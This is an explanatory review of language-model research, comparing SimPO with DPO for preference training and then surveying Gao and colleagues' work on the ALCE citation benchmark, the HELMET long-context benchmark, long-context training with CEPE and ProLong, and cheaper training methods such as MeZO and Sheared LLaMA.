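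The tuning may have favoured SimPO somewhat. Meng and colleagues tuned every method, which many researchers don't do, but SimPO has an extra setting, $\gamma$, to adjust. The ranges they list allow 48 combinations of $\beta$, $\gamma$ and learning rate for SimPO and 12 of $\beta$ and learning rate for DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same point about the extra setting, and reports that its own method, EXPO, which has no such setting, did better than SimPO on a set of dialogues from Anthropic.

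Most of the gain comes from length normalization. In Mistral-Base, removing it cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's, and the model produced long, repetitive text. Removing the margin instead cut the win rate to 16.8%. In Mistral-Instruct, the margin added only 1.2 points.

Meng and colleagues later tried the same changes on DPO. Length normalization raised DPO to 21.0% in Mistral-Base, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% in Mistral-Instruct. They attributed the difference to the data, since winning answers tended to be longer than losing ones in Mistral-Base but about as long in Mistral-Instruct. Adding a margin did not help DPO in either setting. DPO already has a kind of margin, which the reference model sets for each pair. In the made-up example it is $0.1 \times (-16 + 31) = 1.5$. SimPO replaces these individual margins with one constant.

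SimPO also took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation when run on eight H100 graphics processors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. But Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can match the memory saving if developers compute and store the reference model's log probabilities before training.

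### Better data and lost skills

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to choose the preference pairs. SimPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%, and DPO's from 40.3% to 48.2%. Changing the reward model helped DPO more than switching to SimPO had. Meng and colleagues concluded that the choice of algorithm matters less when the data is better. This holds for raw win rates, where the two methods tied at 47.5%, but the length-controlled gap grew slightly, from 4.4 to 5.5 points.

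Users of the released Llama-3 model then complained that it had become worse at other things. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, had fallen from 78.5% to 57.4%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 61.7% to 54.9%. Halving the learning rate nearly removed the damage (77.0% and 62.3%), but the AlpacaEval 2 score dropped from 53.7% to 44.6%. So about nine points of the headline result depended on a learning rate that made the model much worse at maths. The problem isn't unique to SimPO, since DPO also hurt maths scores in the Llama-3-Instruct experiments. Nor does it affect every model equally. With SimPO, Google's Gemma-2-9B went from 51.1% to 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 while its maths and MMLU scores barely changed.

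SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data instead, and measured only modest drift. They warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a trade-off in which DPO can hold a model close to a poor reference model, while SimPO leaves it more open to drift. Adding a term that rewards the model for making winning answers more likely may help prevent drift. In the ArmoRM experiment, this raised the maths score from 55.7% to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 41.4%.

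Meng and colleagues did not design SimPO for safety or honesty, and UltraFeedback is mostly about helpfulness. They point to good results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. SimPO beat DPO on this test in three of the four original settings, but scored lower in Mistral-Base, with 50.7% to DPO's 53.1%.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues from the loss function that the margin keeps raising the model's confidence in winning answers, whether or not they are true. The mathematics is correct, and the push still has half its maximum strength when the margin is reached. But DPO's loss never stops pushing either, and the mathematics doesn't show how much harm this does, which depends on how often the winning answers in the data are false.

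### What do the win rates measure?

An AI judge determined the main results, and in the Instruct settings another model chose the training data. If both models favored the same superficial features, that could have inflated SimPO's scores. This is a real possibility, given the weak results of judges and reward models on LLMBar.

Meng and colleagues include an example that shows the difficulty. Asked what language people in Argentina speak, the Llama-3-Instruct model trained with SimPO names Spanish and then gives a numbered list on dialect, slang and pronunciation. They present this as better formatted and more detailed than GPT-4 Turbo's paragraph. But the question needed one word, and the list says that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" as "sh", which is wrong. (In Argentina that sound belongs to "ll" and "y".)

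In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges on Arena-Hard give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. Across the models tested, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This alone doesn't prove that style drives the overall verdict, because a judge that favors an answer overall may rate it higher on every criterion.

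In their second, more telling experiment, they altered every answer from one model and measured how far its score fell. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%. Sarcasm is the larger change, because it spoils the whole answer, while one false statement leaves the rest intact. Even so, a judge that deducts so little for an important error is a poor guide to accuracy.

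Feuer and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training with DPO. In one case, the Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while instruction following rose by 1.9 points and safety by 5.0, and world knowledge fell by 1.8. They did not run this comparison for SimPO, but they list SimPO among the methods whose main results came only from AI judges.

Some human evidence came the same month from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Meng and colleagues submitted their Gemma-2 model, which they had developed using automatic scores alone. It ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma-2-9B had ranked 36th. So the improvement did not appear only when GPT-4 was the judge. But they report no Arena result for a DPO version, so it is unclear whether SimPO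 was the better method. On Arena-Hard, the DPO version had scored 58.9% and the SimPO version 59.1%.

The Arena result also suggests that AlpacaEval 2 exaggerated the gain. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 17 points above a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena voters may reward style too. Feuer and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena scores for eight leading models correlated at 0.81 with Arena-Hard, but only at 0.65 and 0.68 with two collections of tests that have known answers.

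AlpacaEval 2 corrects for only one superficial feature, length. Meng and colleagues say that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and take this as a sign that SimPO doesn't win by writing more. Their results contradict the claim about win rates in Mistral-Instruct, where the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%. SimPO's answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's in Mistral-Instruct and 26% longer in Mistral-Base, but slightly shorter in Llama-3-Instruct.

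### Later comparisons

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), at Columbia University and the bank Capital One, ran the most useful early check. In *RainbowPO*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs chosen by ArmoRM. After one pass through the data, the length-controlled win rate was 48.0% with SimPO and 38.0% with DPO. After three passes, SimPO's rate was almost unchanged at 48.4%, but DPO's had risen to 43.7%. Meng and colleagues had trained models for only one pass with every method.

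SimPO's advantage almost disappeared when Zhao and colleagues used a second judge, Llama-3-70B. After three passes, SimPO led DPO by 60.9% to 60.1% with length control, but DPO led by 58.2% to 56.5% without it. SimPO's advantage with the first judge therefore depends partly on the choice of judge.

Results for the same method also vary between laboratories. Meng and colleagues got 48.2% from DPO with the same starting model, prompts and reward model, about 10 points more than Zhao and colleagues got from one pass. That difference is as large as the gap between the two methods in Zhao's one-pass test. A comparison is therefore only informative if one team runs both methods with equal care, which later papers don't always do. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, reported 55.9% against SimPO's 53.7%, but they took SimPO's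 score from the SimPO paper.

Zhao and colleagues agree with the original experiments on the two components. Length normalization improved DPO by 2.4 points, and adding a margin did not help. They interpret SimPO's margin as a stand-in for an imaginary reference model that gives every winning answer the same per-token advantage over the losing one. If that is right, the imaginary reference can be mixed with the real one. Doing so raised length-normalized DPO from 44.3% to 47.5%, and with two further changes their method, RainbowPO, reached 51.7%.

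All these scores come from AI judges. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used GSM8K instead, where a program can check the answers. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs made from their own attempts at maths problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
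| 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

The low scores at 3 billion parameters are mostly due to answer format. At 1.5 billion, Li also compared DPO with 19 alternatives, using five runs of each. None was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

Li's settings may explain why SimPO did badly on small models. Li gives $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, so the winner has to lead by 5 in average log probability, making its typical token about 150 times as likely as the loser's. The original experiments used a target lead of 0.12 to 0.8. Li's value of $\beta$ is normal for DPO but about a twentieth of what Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. SimPO's win at 7 billion parameters isn't strong evidence for it, since the lead was 26 problems out of 1,319. Li's broader finding is more believable: model size mattered far more than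 the choice of loss, and differences between methods nearly disappeared on tests unlike the training data.

Researchers were still using SimPO in 2026, mostly as a baseline or as a source of components for other methods. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), SimPO scores above DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but below α-DPO, a newer variant. *SteadyThought* (2026), a paper on reasoning models that think too little, presents SimPO's loss as a remedy for DPO's sensitivity to length. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* uses SimPO's per-token average for the same reason but keeps the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers SimPO beside DPO and two other relatives, and presents such methods as useful additional options rather than replacements for RLHF. Meng and colleagues had left a comparison with PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm,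 to future work.

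## What did Gao's work on citations, long documents and cheaper training find?

Gao also co-wrote two benchmarks, ALCE and HELMET, that use a model for part of the grading. This grading is easier than the judging in LLMBar, because the model can check an answer against a source passage or a known correct answer.

### ALCE: do the sources support the answer?

Chatbots such as Bing Chat and Perplexity cite web pages so that readers can check their claims. The citations help only if the pages support the claims, which researchers had mostly paid people to check. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and two colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that checks citations automatically.

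A system taking the test receives a question, searches a collection of 100-word passages, and writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three of them. ALCE takes 1,000 questions from each of three older datasets:

| Dataset | Type of question | Example | Passages to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | factual but ambiguous | When did the US break away from England? | 21 million from Wikipedia |
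| QAMPARI | factual, with a list as the answer | Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? | the same 21 million |
| ELI5 | how, why or what, from a Reddit forum | How do student loans affect getting a mortgage? | 899 million from the web |

The ASQA example is ambiguous because the US declared independence in 1776 but didn't sign the Treaty of Paris until 1783, so a full answer gives both dates.

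ALCE scores fluency, correctness and citation quality separately. For fluency it uses MAUVE, a statistical comparison with human writing, mainly to catch unnatural text. Correctness on ASQA is the share of the known short answers that appear in the text. On QAMPARI, correctness is measured by precision and recall against the known list, and five correct items count as full recall because users often want only a few examples. ELI5 has no short answers, so InstructGPT broke each human answer into three claims, and a second model checked which of them follow from the system's answer.

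This second model, TRUE, also checks the citations. It has 11 billion parameters and was trained on collections of sentence pairs such as SNLI. Given a source and a sentence, it outputs $\phi(\text{source}, \text{sentence}) = 1$ if the sentence follows from the source and 0 otherwise. Citation recall is the share of sentences for which $\phi = 1$ when the source is all of the sentence's cited passages combined. A sentence without citations scores 0.

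Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant, in sentences that have full support. If a sentence $s$ cites the set of passages $C$, a passage $c$ is irrelevant when

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$$

In words, the passage does not support the sentence by itself, and the others support it without its help.

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The US declared independence in 1776 and signed a peace treaty in 1783", with citations to passage A on the declaration, B on the treaty and C on the Boston Tea Party. Together the passages support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Its precision is 2/3, because A and B are both needed to support the sentence and are enough without C, which makes C irrelevant.

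Now suppose C is also about the treaty. All three passages are useful, but B and C can replace each other, so the rule marks both as irrelevant and precision drops to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this flaw, which arises because TRUE cannot detect partial support. They tried using ChatGPT instead of TRUE, but the results were poor.

Citation scores are also easy to game. A system that returns the top search result and cites it gets 99.4% for both citation recall and precision on ASQA. Its correctness of 35.1% isn't far below ChatGPT's 40.4%, so only its low fluency score reveals the problem. Returning just the first two sentences of the passage fixes the fluency but cuts correctness to 18.9%. ALCE therefore needs to score fluency, correctness and citation quality together.

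### How well ALCE matches human raters

Paid raters checked a sample of answers from ASQA and ELI5. Gao and colleagues found that ALCE matched the raters on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. The raters accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant.

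Individual errors largely cancelled out in the averages. For ChatGPT on ASQA, citation recall was 74.7% according to the raters and 75.3% on ALCE. The match got worse when Gao and colleagues used the score to choose answers. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. In the rated ASQA sample, this raised ALCE's figure by 8.6 points and the raters' figure by 4.6, so almost half the apparent gain came from the grader's mistakes. On ELI5 the gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

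### What the 2023 systems got wrong

The main results for ASQA and ELI5 were as follows. "Supported" is citation recall, the share of sentences with full support.

| System | ASQA correct | ASQA supported | ELI5 correct | ELI5 supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 12.0% | 51.1% |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 40.2% | 84.8% | 11.4% | 69.3% |
| ChatGPT, citations added afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
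| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4% | 73.0% | 18.3% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, 5 passages | 41.5% | 62.9% | 12.8% | 38.3% |

With ordinary prompting, GPT-4 left about half of its ELI5 sentences without full support. Choosing the best of four answers reduced the share of ChatGPT's sentences without full support to 31%, or 40% according to the human raters. QAMPARI was harder, and GPT-4 supported only 27.4% of the items it listed.

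ELI5 questions are open and have many good answers, but a system gets no credit for a true point that the Reddit writer didn't make. The low correctness figures therefore do not mean that most answers were wrong. Raters gave the tested systems 3.5 to 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness on ELI5.

ChatGPT did better on ELI5 when it answered from memory than when it read five passages, because irrelevant passages distracted it. But when Gao and colleagues searched for a passage to match each sentence of the from-memory answers, they often found none with the same content. So a citation that a system adds after writing is a poor sign of where the claim came from.

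Search was another bottleneck. The top five passages contained only 56.8% of the ASQA answers, and the top hundred contained 78.4%. Providing 20 passages instead of five did not help a longer-window version of ChatGPT, but it raised GPT-4's correctness from 41.3% to 44.4%.

ALCE became a common test. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of text generation with evidence, counted nine studies that reused it and found only one other benchmark that researchers had used more than once. Gao and colleagues had only prompted existing models because they lacked training data. Later researchers tried training models to cite. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) used ALCE to test such training, and *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) tested whether models trained to cite on other data could also do so on ALCE's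 questions. Both used TRUE for some of the scoring, so their results share some of its errors. Gao's next benchmark showed that citing gets much harder when the input is long.

### HELMET: can a model use a long document?

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. By 2024, many developers advertised windows of 128K tokens (131,072), about the length of a novel. They usually tested them with a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find a single fact hidden among unrelated essays. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this test predicts anything useful. Gao was the second of eight authors, from Princeton and Intel.

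HELMET covers seven kinds of task, at lengths from 8K to 128K tokens:

| Category | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | find planted facts among similar ones | exact match |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | answer questions from Wikipedia passages | exact match |
| Citations | answer ASQA and QAMPARI questions with sources | most of ALCE's measures |
| Re-ranking | put the passages most relevant to a query first | human relevance labels |
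| Learning from examples | sort texts into numbered classes | accuracy |
| Long-document questions | answer questions about books and film scripts | GPT-4o, word overlap or accuracy |
| Summarisation | summarise novels and legal cases | GPT-4o |

Yen and colleagues ran 59 models and used 35 instruction-tuned ones to measure correlations between tasks. The needle test's rank correlation with each type of realistic task was at most 0.8. One reason is that most models scored nearly 100% or nearly 0%, so the test could not separate good models from very good ones. Another is that a planted fact stands out among unrelated essays. In HELMET's RAG tasks, the passages without the answer came from a search engine's results for the same question, so the model has to tell relevant text from text that only looks relevant. RAG scores predicted performance on other realistic tasks better than needle scores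 did.

Four well-known models show how far the results can diverge:

| Model | Needle, 128K | RAG, 128K | Re-ranking, 128K | Citations, 8K | Citations, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 36.3 | 2.9 |

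Both Llama models found the needle every time but produced almost no correct answers with valid citations at 128K. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually missed the needle but nearly matched GPT-4o on HELMET overall, so the needle test can overstate or understate a model's long-context ability. Results in the seven categories did not always agree either, and Yen and colleagues advise developers to test several of them.

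### GPT-4o as a grader

Earlier benchmarks mostly graded summaries with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. One Mistral model repeated one sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times and still scored 12.3, not far below the 17.0 that GPT-4o averaged on novels at 128K tokens.

Yen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead. For some of the questions about books and scripts, it sees the correct answer and grades the model's answer from 0 to 3. For summaries, it first splits the reference summary into separate claims. Recall $R$ is the share of these claims that the model's summary supports, and precision $P$ is the share of the model's sentences that the reference supports. The score is

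$$\text{fluency} \times \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where fluency is 0 or 1. A fluent summary with 60% recall and 40% precision scores 0.48, and the one about grammar scores 0. A true detail that the reference omits counts against the model, although for legal cases a longer reference reduces this problem.

Yen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judging by hand on a small sample. They read 105 of the claims GPT-4o had extracted and found all of them accurate. They then compared their own verdicts with GPT-4o's on ten generated summaries from each dataset. Agreement (kappa) was 0.76 for recall and 0.91 for precision on novels, and 0.72 and 0.83 on legal cases. Most disagreements were about partial support, where GPT-4o was more lenient about missing details such as a judge's name. These figures cover summaries by only two models, neither from OpenAI, so they don't rule out that GPT-4o favours its own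 summaries. The scores give little sign of this, since Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o on summaries at 128K by 46.4 to 43.2.

The claim that HELMET ranks models more sensibly than earlier benchmarks has weaker support. No large human ranking of long-context models existed, so Yen and colleagues relied on the expectation that a larger model should beat a smaller one from the same family. The older benchmark ∞Bench ranked Llama-3.1-8B above the 70B version, while HELMET's average ranks the 70B version higher. But HELMET's RAG tasks also put the smaller model ahead at 128K tokens.

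### Helping models read more: CEPE and ProLong

Processing long text takes a lot of compute and memory because a standard model compares each token with all the earlier ones and stores data about it at every layer. In *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding*, Yen, Gao and Chen (2024) proposed CEPE, a method that needs less of both. A small encoder with 435 million parameters processes the extra text in chunks of 256 tokens. The main model, LLaMA-2-7B, stays frozen, but each of its layers gains a cross-attention module that gives it access to the encoder's output. Position numbering restarts in every chunk, so position numbers never exceed those used in training.

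CEPE was trained on sequences of 8K tokens and still worked at 128K. At that length, it ran 9.9 times as fast as YaRN, a rival method that fine-tunes the whole model, and used 38.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 235.6. Its main weakness is that the encoder reads each chunk separately, so its encoding of one chunk can't draw on the others. On TREC, a question-sorting task, LLaMA-2 scored 87.7% when it read 40 examples directly, but only 47.5% when 38 of them went through CEPE's encoder. Yen and colleagues tested only LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion parameters.

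Much of the evidence for CEPE is about perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Gao's next project, *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), cast doubt on perplexity as a guide to performance on realistic long-text tasks. Perplexity kept improving as the share of long documents in the training data rose, but performance on those tasks got worse once the share was too high. Gao and Alexander Wettig shared first authorship of the four-author paper.

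They used HELMET tasks to develop ProLong, which extends Llama-3-8B's context window from 8K tokens to 512K. The best training mixture was about 60% long text and 40% short. The final mixture has 30% code repositories, 30% books, 3% textbooks and 37% short documents. Training on code alone worked best for finding exact entries, while books worked better for summaries and learning from examples. The model trained on 20 billion tokens at a length of 64K, then another 20 billion at up to 512K.

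Training on longer sequences improved results even on shorter tests. After 4 billion extra tokens of training, the re-ranking score at 64K rose from 22.8 to 28.0 when the training length stayed at 64K, and to 32.9 when it increased to 512K. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because longer documents have room for many more long-range links. A link between the first and last token of a 64K stretch can occur in only one place in a 64K document, so eight such documents have eight places for it, while one 512K document with the same total number of tokens has about 459,000.

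Another surprise was that ordinary short chats were enough for instruction tuning. Replacing 1% of them with artificial long examples lowered the average score from 55.7 to 54.1.

With 128K-token inputs, ProLong averaged 49.4 on HELMET, compared with 46.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, 49.7 for Llama-3.1-70B and 64.8 for GPT-4o. ProLong beat Llama-3.1-8B in every category except citations, where both scored close to zero. Its long-context training used 5% as many tokens as Llama-3.1's.

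Since Gao and colleagues had tuned ProLong on some of these tasks, results on other tests matter more. In NoCha, models judge pairs of contradictory claims about recent novels, and guessing gets 25% of pairs right. Although ProLong could accept a whole novel, it got only 28.4% on books under 75K tokens and less than 25% on longer ones, so it could not reliably reason about them. The recipe is also untested on larger models and other model families.

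CEPE and ProLong set out to extend models' context windows, but window size soon stopped being the main obstacle. Llama-3.1-8B had a 128K-token window in 2024, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million tokens. A large window doesn't mean a model uses it well, and HELMET's scores don't show how well the models of late 2026 do so, because the newest models it covers are from early 2025.

### Cheaper training

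MeZO reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a model. Ordinary training works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affects the loss, which can take 12 times as much memory as running the model. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, estimate the direction from two ordinary runs. Sadhika Malladi and Gao were equal first authors of the seven. MeZO nudges all parameters $\theta$ by a small random amount $\epsilon z$, measures the loss $L$, does the same in the opposite direction, and updates

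$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{L(\theta + \epsilon z) - L(\theta - \epsilon z)}{2\epsilon} \, z$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It saves only the random seed and regenerates $z$ when needed. A graphics card with 80 gigabytes could then train a 30-billion-parameter model instead of a 2.7-billion one. With a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO matched or came within 1% of ordinary fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks. However, it took 20,000 steps instead of 625, though each step is faster, and it worked only with prompts like those in LM-BFF. Later methods eased both limits. Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, removed the need for task-specific prompts, and *FZOO* (2025) reports higher accuracy than MeZO with a third of the forward passes.

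*Sheared LLaMA* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2023), on which Gao was second of four authors, makes a small model by cutting down a large one. Xia and colleagues started from LLaMA2-7B and chose a target shape, such as the number of layers and their width. Their algorithm learns which parts to remove to reach this shape with the least damage. They then continued training on 50 billion tokens, with more data from the subjects where the pruned model lagged. The 2.7-billion-parameter version averaged 56.7% on 11 tasks, against 55.7% for OpenLLaMA-3B-v2, which had trained on a trillion tokens. It used about 3% of the computing power that OpenLLaMA-3B-v2 did. This saving depends on the larger model, which scored 64.6%, already having been trained. Xia and colleagues did not test the method on models above 7 billion parameters.

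Metadata conditioning speeds up the first stage of training, on raw text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), of which Gao was first author, each document begins with its web address, which may help the model distinguish an encyclopaedia from a forum. The researchers left the addresses out of the last part of training so that the model would also work without them. The speedup was up to 33%, but they did not repeat the main runs and could not explain why the method works. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a drawback in tests on artificial languages. Models trained with such labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer.
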